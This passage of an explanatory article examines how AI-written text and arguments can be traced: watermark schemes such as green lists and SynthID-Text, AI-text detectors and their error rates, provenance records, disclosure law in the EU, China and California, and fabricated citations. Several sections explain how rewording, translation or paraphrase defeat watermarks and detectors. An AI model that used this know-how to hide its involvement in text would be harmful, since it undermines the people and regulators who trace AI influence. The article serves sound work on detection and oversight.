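2. One member of each pair, the speaker, talks to an AI. Chance decides whether the AI argues against the closure or has a neutral chat. If it argues, chance also decides whether it relies on teachers' pay or on long bus rides.
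3. The next day the speaker discusses the closure with the other member, the listener, who has had no contact with the AI and doesn't know what it said.
4. The researchers ask listeners for their opinion and their reasons, both that day and a month later.

Comparing listeners whose partners heard an argument with listeners whose partners had a neutral chat would show how the argument affected the listeners' beliefs. The random choice between two arguments would show whether speakers had passed on the reasons themselves. If listeners mentioned teachers' pay more often when the AI had used it, the argument must have reached them through the speaker, however much the wording had changed. This applies the idea behind the random choice between "mug" and "cup" to reasons.

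The effect would probably be small. Suppose the AI leads an extra 30% of speakers to argue against the closure, and each of them moves the listener by 4.7 points, as the ordinary online workers did in the persuasion contests. The average listener would then move by 0.3 × 4.7, or about 1.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/d²

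listeners, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. If σ is 25 points, that comes to about 5,000 pairs in each group, or 20,000 people for the main comparison alone. Researchers have run persuasion experiments several times that size, but here both members of every pair would have to be available to talk at the same time.

Having speakers write a message for listeners to read later would be cheaper. Carlson used a similar design to compare people who read a news article with people who read someone's message about it. But listeners couldn't object or ask questions, so the experiment could miss some of the influence Joan would have on Walt in a real conversation.

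## Can a text be traced to an AI after a person has rewritten it?

An investigator can often trace a rewritten text to an AI if it keeps long stretches of the AI's wording, but can't do so reliably from the text alone if it keeps only the reasoning. The two main tools are watermarks, which the AI company tests for with a secret key, and AI-text detectors, which need no key. Detectors are much better at estimating how much AI text a large collection contains than at judging a single speech.

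### How a watermark gets into the words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the green-list scheme, which is the easiest watermark to follow by hand. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically has 50,000 or more to choose from. For each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
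2. The software puts the previous token through a fixed formula, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Suppose the chatbot has just written "the real" in its answer to Joan, and could continue with "saving" or "reduction". If "reduction" is green after "real" and "saving" is red, the bonus makes "reduction" somewhat more likely. The lists change with the preceding word, so the scheme doesn't favor any word everywhere. The bonus hardly matters when only one word fits. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" even if that word is red.

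Anyone who has the formula can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without having the model. The test is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds chance. Only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should score above 4.

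With γ = 0.5, a 200-token answer would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If it contains 140, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 100 million tries. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated around 500 watermarked passages of this length, 98.4% scored above 4. The passages they missed were mostly ones where the model had few plausible next tokens, for example when it was reproducing memorized text.

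The figure of 3 in 100,000 assumes that each token is like a separate coin flip, which isn't quite true. If "closure" happens to be green after "school", a speech that says "school closure" 20 times gets 20 green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair of words only once helps, but *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that people favor some word sequences over others, which can still make unmarked text look more or less suspicious than it should. Before anyone uses a watermark as evidence against a person, they should run the test on a lot of ordinary human writing.

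### What rewording does to the count

Suppose Joan keeps 50 of those 200 tokens and rewords the rest. The 50 she keeps are still 70% green, which gives 35 green tokens. Half of the 150 new ones will be green by chance, which adds 75. The expected count is then 110, and z is only about 1.4. About one unmarked text in 13 scores that high.

A longer text would help, because z grows with the square root of the length. With 55% of the tokens green, the formula simplifies to

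z = 0.1 × √T,

so the expected score reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words. Even then, only about half of such texts would pass the threshold. A three-minute speech is perhaps 400 words, and would average about 2.3.

This calculation assumes that Joan keeps whole passages, which makes the watermark easier to detect. Each green list depends on the previous token, so a token she keeps counts only if she also keeps the one before it. If the quarter she keeps were scattered at random, only a sixteenth of the neighboring pairs would survive, and she would have to write about 25,600 tokens before the expected score reached 4.

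If someone retells an AI's argument from memory a month later, saying "Most of that money is teachers, and the kids will need teachers wherever they go," about half her words will be on the watermark's green list, as in anyone's speech. A longer speech would not make the AI's text easier to detect, because the retelling contains no watermark signal.

People who rewrite a text while looking at it can keep enough of the original wording for a watermark to be detected. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) recruited 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked passages for *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. The students knew they were trying to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and the best performers could win $100. On average, their rewrites still became detectable after about 800 tokens, at a threshold that only 1 in 100,000 unmarked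 texts should pass. The green list in these tests held a quarter of the vocabulary, so this implies that a little under 32% of the rewritten tokens were green, instead of the 25% expected in unmarked text. Names, long words and stock phrases are hard to avoid when the meaning has to stay the same.

Paraphrasing by other AI models weakened the watermark less than the students' rewriting did. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. After machine paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for 600. This is accurate enough to study where AI text ends up, but not to accuse one person of using AI.

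Other watermarks have similar limits. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested a different design in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. They could reliably detect the watermark in 35 tokens of text after randomly changing 40–50% of them, though with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100. But random changes leave the surviving words in order, whereas a person might restructure the whole paragraph. When the model was answering instructions, as a chatbot does, they could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of its replies, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

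Some researchers have tried to mark the meaning instead of the words. SemStamp, proposed by Abe Hou and colleagues in 2023, uses a secret key to divide possible meanings into permitted and forbidden regions, and the model writes only sentences that fall in the permitted ones. The mark survived paraphrase better than earlier ones because a paraphrase usually means nearly the same thing and so often stays in the permitted region. But each sentence counts as only one observation, which is a problem for someone like Joan. If a quarter of meanings were permitted, three sentences about teachers' pay would all be permitted by chance one time in 64.

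Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions about the attacker's abilities, any watermark can be removed without damaging the text. This matters more for people trying to hide an AI's involvement than for Joan, who isn't trying to hide anything and loses the watermark by using her own words.

### SynthID-Text

The watermark in Claude is a version of SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each word by a method called tournament sampling:

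1. The model works out the probabilities for the next token as usual. The software draws several candidates from them, say eight, and may draw the same word more than once.
2. A secret key and the last few tokens give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance settles ties.
4. The winners meet again with fresh scores, and so on until one is left. That becomes the next token.

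The detector recalculates the scores, which average about one half in unmarked text. The average is higher in marked text because higher-scoring words win the contests. When two different words compete, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, because it has a score of 0 only if both words do. When both candidates are the same word, the contest has no effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. A short factual answer about a school budget would probably carry a weak mark for the same reason.

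The tournament does not have to change how likely a word is overall. Before anyone knows the key, each of the eight candidates has the same chance of winning, so a word wins as often as it would in an ordinary draw. SynthID-Text also has a mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark. According to Nature Asia, Google tested the quality-preserving version on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers.

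Google began adding the text watermark to its products in 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). Anthropic started marking content from new Claude models in August 2026 to comply with European law, and has since extended the mark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, but the mark may be unreliable for six of them when a developer changes certain settings.

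Few people can check for these marks, though. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, but only for photos, video and audio, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). A parent could use it to check the picture on Joan's leaflet but not the words underneath.

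Each company has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text. A positive result wouldn't identify Joan's conversation, because the mark contains nothing about the user or the chat.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a model has a watermark at all. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's without the key. The test asked the model to copy a line containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. Since a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, it should make certain digits favor certain words. None of ten versions of the test found a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one. A redesigned test found a pattern, but Claude refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digit strings more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules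 fixed in advance. An open model with no watermark produced a pattern about as strong. For now, investigators have to rely on the company's own detector.

### A marked text with a human argument

A watermark shows that a model probably chose some of the words, but not that it supplied the argument. Suppose another member of Joan's board writes his speech in Spanish and has Claude translate it. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the reasoning is entirely his. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

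Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people draft themselves and then have Claude clean up. Whether the watermark can be detected in these depends on how much Claude changes. If Claude corrects only spelling and punctuation, Anthropic expects the text to contain too few marked words for detection.

Translation can also hide a text's AI origin. Anthropic warns that the mark may no longer be detectable after someone translates Claude's text into another language, even though the argument is still Claude's.

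### Detectors that have no key

AI-text detectors work on text from any company's AI models, but they have to infer its origin from style. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is to a language model, since AI writing tends to be unusually predictable.

Vendors claim almost perfect accuracy for their AI detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites claims of 99.98% for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% for GPTZero, along with a claim that GPTZero wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. In a small independent test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. But even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would classify 200 of them without an error about one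 time in seven.

Writing from before ChatGPT is a tougher test, because almost every passage a detector flags as AI-generated must be a mistake. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran both detectors on essays that applicants sent to an American public policy program from 2020 to 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used web pages archived before 2022.

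| Human writing | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays (Isley and colleagues) | GPTZero, "AI" label with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
| The same essays | Pangram, "AI" label | 0.1% or less |
| The same essays | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" label | 1.4–2.8% |
| English-only web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | Pangram's free model | 4.5% |
| Web pages partly in English | Pangram's free model | 28.5% |
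| Random sample of 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4, the paid version | 0.01% (2 pages) |

The free model's developers made no promise about how it would perform on web text, so Visokay and colleagues set its English threshold themselves. They chose a level that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts in a standard collection, but the rate was several times higher on real web pages. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, so menus and templates may have caused them. An error rate measured on one kind of writing may therefore not hold for another, and nobody seems to have measured one for speeches to school boards.

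Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and nobody knows which was right. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second. It found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

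### How many flagged texts are human

A detector with a low error rate can still make many false accusations if AI wrote few of the texts. Suppose a school district receives 10,000 letters about closures, and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 450 AI letters and 95 human ones. So about 17% of the letters it flags were written by people.

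In general, if p is the true share of AI texts, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged texts that are human is

(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps].

If f is 0.1%, as with the stricter labels on the admissions essays, about 2% of the flagged letters are human. If f is 4.5%, as with the free model on English web pages, 49% are human. If AI wrote half of the letters instead of 5%, about 1% of the letters flagged by the original detector would be human. Even with a good detector, people need to know roughly how common AI letters are to interpret a flag.

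Checking several texts by the same person increases the risk. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' study wrote five essays. In the worst year, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays as AI or mixed, but 11.9% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. If the mistakes were independent, the expected figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵ ≈ 13%.

Anyone who ran every speech Joan had ever given through a detector would probably find one that looked suspicious.

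Human readers aren't a substitute for detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which of 100 essays AI had written, and scored their guesses against GPTZero's labels. The officers' AUC was 0.70, which is better than chance but much worse than the detectors'.

### Text that a person and an AI wrote together

Partly AI-written text is hard for most detectors to classify. GPTZero's label "AI written" includes human writing that an AI has rewritten, so, like a watermark, it can appear on a person's own argument. Its "mixed" label covers everything from a sentence borrowed from an AI to a borrowed essay. Isley and colleagues left "mixed" labels out of their main analysis because these labels caused too many false positives, so the analysis missed applicants who used AI for only part of an essay.

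Visokay and colleagues compared two detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with current AI models. In the typical text, the AI had produced 77% of the tokens. Pangram's free model flagged 94.2% of these texts and Binoculars flagged only 34.1%, although the two were about equally good at detecting English text written entirely by AI. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal for mixed writing, which is what autocomplete produces. Joan's email to parents, with one accepted suggestion and a sentence about her daughter's teacher, would probably be even harder to detect because it is mostly her own words.

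A text can also be too ambiguous for any detector. In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved that a detector's AUC can be no higher than

1/2 + D − D²/2,

where D measures how different AI writing and human writing are. It is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test could achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If D were 0.2, the best possible AUC would be 0.68. For AI text that nobody has edited, D still seems to be close to 1, given how few mistakes the best detectors make. But every sentence that Joan rewrites makes her speech more like other human writing.

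The usual reply is that more text can make up for a small difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite an analysis by Souradip Chakraborty and others showing that an ideal detector will always succeed if it has enough samples. Joan's speech is only one sample, but a researcher estimating how much of the text in ten thousand speeches came from AI has plenty of samples.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

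To estimate how much of a collection is AI text, a researcher doesn't have to decide which texts are AI. She only needs to know how often the detector is wrong. With the same symbols as before, the share of texts that it flags will be

q = ps + (1 − p)f,

and solving for the true share gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If a detector flags 20% of a town's letters, and it catches 70% of AI letters and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, then the true share of AI letters is (20 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 23%. Like the correction for people's faulty memories of their sources, this gives only the overall share and doesn't identify which letters came from AI.

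Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated false positives from pages archived before 2022, separately for different languages, lengths and types of site, and used collections of known AI writing to estimate how much AI text the detectors missed. By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Newspapers seem to use less AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that detected it in roughly 9%.

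The interval for web pages is probably too narrow. Much of the AI writing used to measure how much the detectors miss came from models from around 2023, especially for languages other than English. If the detectors miss more of what newer models write, the true share is higher than 24%.

Weixin Liang and colleagues developed a method that skips the detector and works directly from word counts:

1. Collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, and have a model produce AI versions.
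2. Measure how often each word appears in the human texts and in the AI ones. This gives the probability of any text *x* if a person wrote it, P(*x*), and if an AI did, Q(*x*).
3. Treat the collection under study as a mixture, in which a share α comes from AI. The probability of each text is then (1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*).
4. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable.

An invented example with a single word shows why this can work so well. Suppose "underscore" appears in 2% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences, and 5.6% of the sentences in a collection. The share of sentences from AI is then (5.6 − 2)/(20 − 2), or 20%. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

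Yet the same word is almost useless for judging a single sentence. Humans wrote 29% of the sentences that contain "underscore", and 80% of the AI sentences don't contain it. These errors average out over thousands of sentences.

This method needs examples of AI writing that resemble the AI text in the collection. If people now use a different model or different instructions, the word frequencies will be wrong, and so will the estimate of α.

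The excess-vocabulary method of Dmitry Kobak and colleagues avoids that problem because it uses no AI examples. The researcher extends each word's trend from the years before ChatGPT to estimate the share of texts that should contain the word now. The excess is the actual share minus the expected share. If trends predict that 3% of letters to a council will contain at least one word from a list, and 15% do, then people used AI on at least 12% of the letters. The true share could be much higher, because many letters written with AI won't contain any word on the list.

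That minimum is reliable only if people haven't changed their own vocabulary, and the podcast studies suggest they have. If people have picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT and now write it unaided, the method will count some letters written by people as AI-written. A word list from 2024 would also miss much of what newer models write, because they have dropped most of the telltale words.

### Wording without persuasion

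The share of pages that contain AI text also differs from the share of people's reading that happens on those pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, about four fifths of the growth came from the websites with the fewest important links, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. AI text was less common on the most central sites (11.6%) than on the least central ones (27.5%). Some pages on the least central sites may have hardly any readers, so they may change few people's minds.

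All these methods measure wording. If the school board's clerk has Claude rewrite the meeting minutes, the minutes will probably carry a strong watermark and be flagged by a detector, although they persuaded nobody. Both tests would miss Joan's speech, although a chatbot changed her vote. When a person keeps the AI's wording, that wording can overstate how much their opinion changed, as it did in the first autocomplete experiment.

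## Can records and disclosure rules show that an AI shaped a text?

A record made during writing can show what an AI contributed even after a person has reworded it, but only if the right program was recording and someone kept the file. Laws in Europe, China and California don't require writers to keep such a record. These laws deal mainly with AI's wording, and in Europe a newspaper that properly reviews an AI-written column doesn't have to mention the AI.

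### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the date on a photograph. Anyone can change ordinary metadata, so a group of technology and media companies, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, created the C2PA standard for signing it. If Joan downloaded the chatbot's answer as a PDF with a C2PA record, it would work like this:

1. The chatbot's software lists facts about the file, for instance that an AI model generated it.
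2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed even a comma.
3. The company signs the list and the hash with a secret key. A certificate, like those that identify websites, shows that the key belongs to the company.
4. A program that opens the PDF recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the company signed this record and nobody has altered the file since.

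The signer is usually the company that makes the software, not the writer. Its signature is evidence of where the file came from, but not that the $250,000 figure is correct.

When Joan copies the paragraph about teachers' pay into an email, the record isn't copied with it, because it is attached to the PDF. Recent versions of the standard also let software embed the record in plain text as invisible characters. These characters can survive copying but not retyping, and once Joan changes a word, the record's hash no longer matches the text.

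The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content requires signed metadata for most files. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, points out that only C2PA fits the code's description. But the code exempts free-form text because such text can't carry metadata, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

### Records of the writing process

Some editing programs record a text as it develops. HaLLMark, a research system that Naimul Hoque and colleagues described in 2024, stores a writer's prompts and the model's replies and shows how they relate to the text. Thirteen creative writers tried it, and the researchers found that it helped the writers keep a sense of control and ownership. Grammarly sells a similar tool, Authorship, which records whether the writer typed a passage, pasted it or generated it with AI, and can replay the session.

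If Joan had written her speech in such a program, the log might show that she typed a paragraph in favor of closing the school, asked the chatbot about the budget, deleted her paragraph, and then wrote the point about teachers' pay in her own words. Nobody could learn that from the finished speech. The log would be strong evidence of where the point came from and weaker evidence that it changed her mind.

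These tools are much better at showing that someone used an AI than at showing that they didn't. If Joan reads the answer on her phone and writes the speech on her laptop, the log will correctly show that she typed every word, but it won't show that she used a chatbot. A student can produce the same kind of record deliberately by retyping an AI's essay.

A complete log also contains false starts and abandoned opinions. Joan may not want parents to see that she began by arguing for the closure. If she decides who sees the log, she can withhold it when it's embarrassing. Giving her employer that decision may lead her to work out her opinions somewhere that isn't logged.

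### Searching a company's stored answers

An AI company could keep a copy of everything its model writes and let investigators search the copies. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2023:

1. The company converts each stored answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. An investigator submits a text, and the software converts it in the same way.
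3. The software finds the stored answer with the most similar list.
4. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the software reports a match.

The researchers also built a program to paraphrase AI text. Paraphrasing cut the share of AI texts caught by the detector DetectGPT from 70% to under 5%. Searching a database of 15 million answers still found 80–97% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human writing.

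The result is impressive, but the program reworded whole passages and kept their content. Joan took one point from a long answer and added a mention of her daughter's teacher, so her speech may not closely resemble anything in the database.

Common arguments cause the opposite problem. A board member in another state might work out unaided that pupils will need teachers wherever they go. Thousands of people have probably asked chatbots about school closures, so the database will contain that point many times. A search by meaning can't distinguish a paraphrase from the same point reached independently, so it may match his speech to an answer he never saw.

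More stored answers also mean more chances of a false match. If answers matched independently of each other, and the threshold stayed where it gave a 1% false alarm rate with 15 million answers, the rate with N answers would be

1 − 0.99^(N / 15,000,000).

With a billion answers, the figure is about 49%. Real answers repeat each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. The company could require closer matches, but it would then miss more paraphrases.

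Searching only Joan's own chats would remove most false matches, but the company would have to keep those chats under her name, including any she wanted to delete. Even a search that returned only "yes" or "no" could expose a confidential text to someone who guessed roughly what it contained.

Each company would also have only its own models' answers. A search of OpenAI's database couldn't find an argument from Claude, and no company has a copy of what someone generates with an open model on their own computer. The European code leaves logging optional. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats logging as better suited to text than to other content but not sufficient by itself.

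### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark the systems' output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Deployers, who use AI for professional purposes, must tell readers when AI generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

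Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, on 24 July. The regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, but delayed nothing else. The marking duty now applies to old and new systems alike.

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation as standard editing, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. If a chatbot thoroughly rewrites Joan's own argument, its provider must therefore mark the result, even though the reasoning is hers. Some providers mark more than they have to. For example, Claude's watermark can appear on a translation.

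Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Freshfields explains that the code requires a watermark only in text of more than 200 tokens. A signatory could therefore choose not to mark short autocomplete suggestions like those in the writing experiments.

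Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that an investigator doesn't have to try each company's detector in turn. They must also give independent researchers, journalists and fact-checkers free access with no volume limits. The public may get less access, because PLMJ describes the code as limiting watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, although the Commission's guidelines require detection to be available to people who may see the content.

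The European Commission also advises providers not to process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and doesn't require them to keep a full history of a text's origin and changes.

### A columnist and a chatbot

Marta, an invented columnist, works for a newspaper in Lisbon. A chatbot drafts 600 words for her, arguing that closing a village school would save little because the pupils would still need teachers. She cuts half the draft, rewrites most of the rest and adds an interview with a parent. Her editor checks the facts and publishes the column under her name.

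The chatbot's provider has to mark the draft because the chatbot wrote new text rather than editing Marta's. Article 50 doesn't require Marta to keep the mark, and her revisions may well make it undetectable.

Any duty to label the column falls on the newspaper. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, an employed journalist isn't a separate deployer, and a newspaper remains the deployer when a freelancer uses the AI on its behalf and under its control. The rule covers this kind of text because the column gives the public opinions and facts about a public service, and the rule applies to local issues too.

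But the newspaper doesn't have to label it, because the law exempts text that meets two conditions. A knowledgeable person must have reviewed the substance, or an editor must have had real control over it, and someone must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts. Small changes to the story would change the result:

| What happened | Must the provider mark the AI's text? | Must the newspaper label the column? |
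|---|---|---|
| The editor checked the substance of Marta's revised draft | Yes | No |
| The editor only corrected the spelling | Yes | Yes |
| The editor approved the column, then an AI rewrote its argument and nobody checked it | Yes | Yes |
| Marta wrote the column, an AI corrected her grammar and the editor checked the substance | No | No |
| Marta read the chatbot's draft, closed it and wrote every word herself | Yes, on the draft | No |

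In the last row the column contains no AI text to label, even if the draft changed Marta's mind.

The rules are less clear if Marta publishes the column in her own paid newsletter. She would then be the deployer, because she regularly earns money from the newsletter. An individual can hold editorial responsibility, so her careful review might be enough. However, none of the Commission's examples involves a writer checking her own AI draft.

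Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But publishers that follow the code only have to document how they review AI text and who is responsible, not each review. Someone investigating Marta's column a year later might find no label, no detectable watermark and no record of the chatbot's draft, even though everyone had followed the law.

### China and California

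China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text. In many uses, AI services must add a visible notice to the text they generate. They must also add a hidden label to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers.

The measures have no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so a Chinese columnist who posted the chatbot's draft unchanged would have to declare it, however carefully her editor had checked it. If she revised it as thoroughly as Marta did, it's much less clear whether the column would still count as AI-generated, because the measures don't say how much rewriting is enough. Copying the words out of the file would also remove the hidden label.

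Users can ask a Chinese AI service for text without a visible AI label. The service must then tell them that they are responsible for labeling it, and must keep a log of who received the text for at least six months. That log could be more useful than the label for tracing a text, though it is also more intrusive.

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to Marta's column even if the chatbot had written all of it.

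### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Disclosure makes mistakes easier to correct. A newspaper that had recorded its use of a faulty chatbot could find the affected columns and recheck them. Researchers could also test detectors on published articles whose origin they knew. But voluntary disclosure is rare. In the 2025 audit of American newspapers, a manual check of 100 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use found only five that disclosed any.

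The privacy objection is strongest when a record could identify the writer. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization, complained that the second draft of the European code addressed privacy for watermarks and logging but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable method. It did not think general data protection law was enough. Someone who reports wrongdoing anonymously might use an AI to disguise her writing style, and a record meant to show the AI's involvement could reveal who she is.

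Labels can also be unfair to writers who used an AI only a little, since an AI label can make readers doubt even a true headline. The first draft of the code would have made publishers distinguish fully AI-generated text from AI-assisted text, but the final version dropped that requirement, as Freshfields notes. Publishers may choose an icon that makes the distinction or a basic one that doesn't. Meta worries that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.

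Enforcement is the hardest problem. A regulator may be able to catch a newspaper that pastes in a chatbot's text, but not a columnist who puts the chatbot's argument in her own words. A law requiring her to disclose where the argument came from would depend on her remembering, so it would mostly burden honest people who remember their sources.

The European exception seems a reasonable compromise for readers, because someone has checked the column and is answerable for it, but it's much worse for research. Established newspapers review what they publish, so they can leave their AI-assisted columns unlabeled, while text that nobody has checked must be labeled. A researcher who counted labels could therefore miss much of the AI-assisted writing that people read.

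It would be more useful for research if newspapers kept drafts and prompts privately for a fixed period and let researchers examine a random sample with the writers' consent. Those records could reveal the chatbot's part in Marta's column without labeling the column. They could do so even in the version where she wrote every word herself, provided she had saved the chat. But the writers who refused consent might be the ones who relied on AI most, and some of the others would probably stop asking the chatbot anything they didn't want a researcher to read.

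## Has AI-written reasoning entered research papers, peer reviews and court rulings?

AI-written text has entered research papers, peer reviews and court rulings. One American trial court denied a petition in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, probably invented by an AI. It is much harder to show that an AI's reasoning changed a result. The best evidence on that comes from peer review at a machine-learning conference, where researchers can compare thousands of decisions.

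### Invented citations as tracers

A language model predicts a reference piece by piece, as it does any other text, so it sometimes cites a work that nobody wrote. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, show an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent article on single-session mental health treatment. The people it listed as authors had published together, and the page numbers were plausible for the journal. The DOI (an article's permanent identifier) began like the journal's real ones.

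An invented reference can serve as a tracer, a distinctive item whose reappearance shows where an AI's output has travelled. Suppose the chatbot had supported its point about teachers' pay with an invented study, "Hartley and Osei (2019)". Joan could rewrite every sentence and still keep those names, because changing them would make the citation useless. If Walt then mentioned Hartley and Osei to parents, we could be fairly sure that the reference had come from the chatbot. We can also check whether a cited study exists, which gives us a test that the word "delve" doesn't.

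Plenty of AI-assisted writing contains no fabricated references to trace it by. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which nearly 20% of GPT-4o's 176 references were fabricated. At that rate, someone who pasted in three unchecked references would have about an even chance of avoiding a fake (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Some research tools are designed to almost never invent a reference. In one such design, the model writes only an identifier for a retrieved document, and ordinary software fills in the reference from a database (Tay, 2025, *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*).

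### Counting references to nothing

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examines the references in accepted papers from four leading computer science conferences. A program looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it can't find. The study counts only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, ignoring minor errors such as a wrong year. Usually less than 1% of references had either problem. But papers have long reference lists, and in 2025 about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and at USENIX Security contained at least two likely fakes. Some likely fakes were in award-winning papers.

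Papers with fabricated citations have passed expert review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, each of which got past three to five reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

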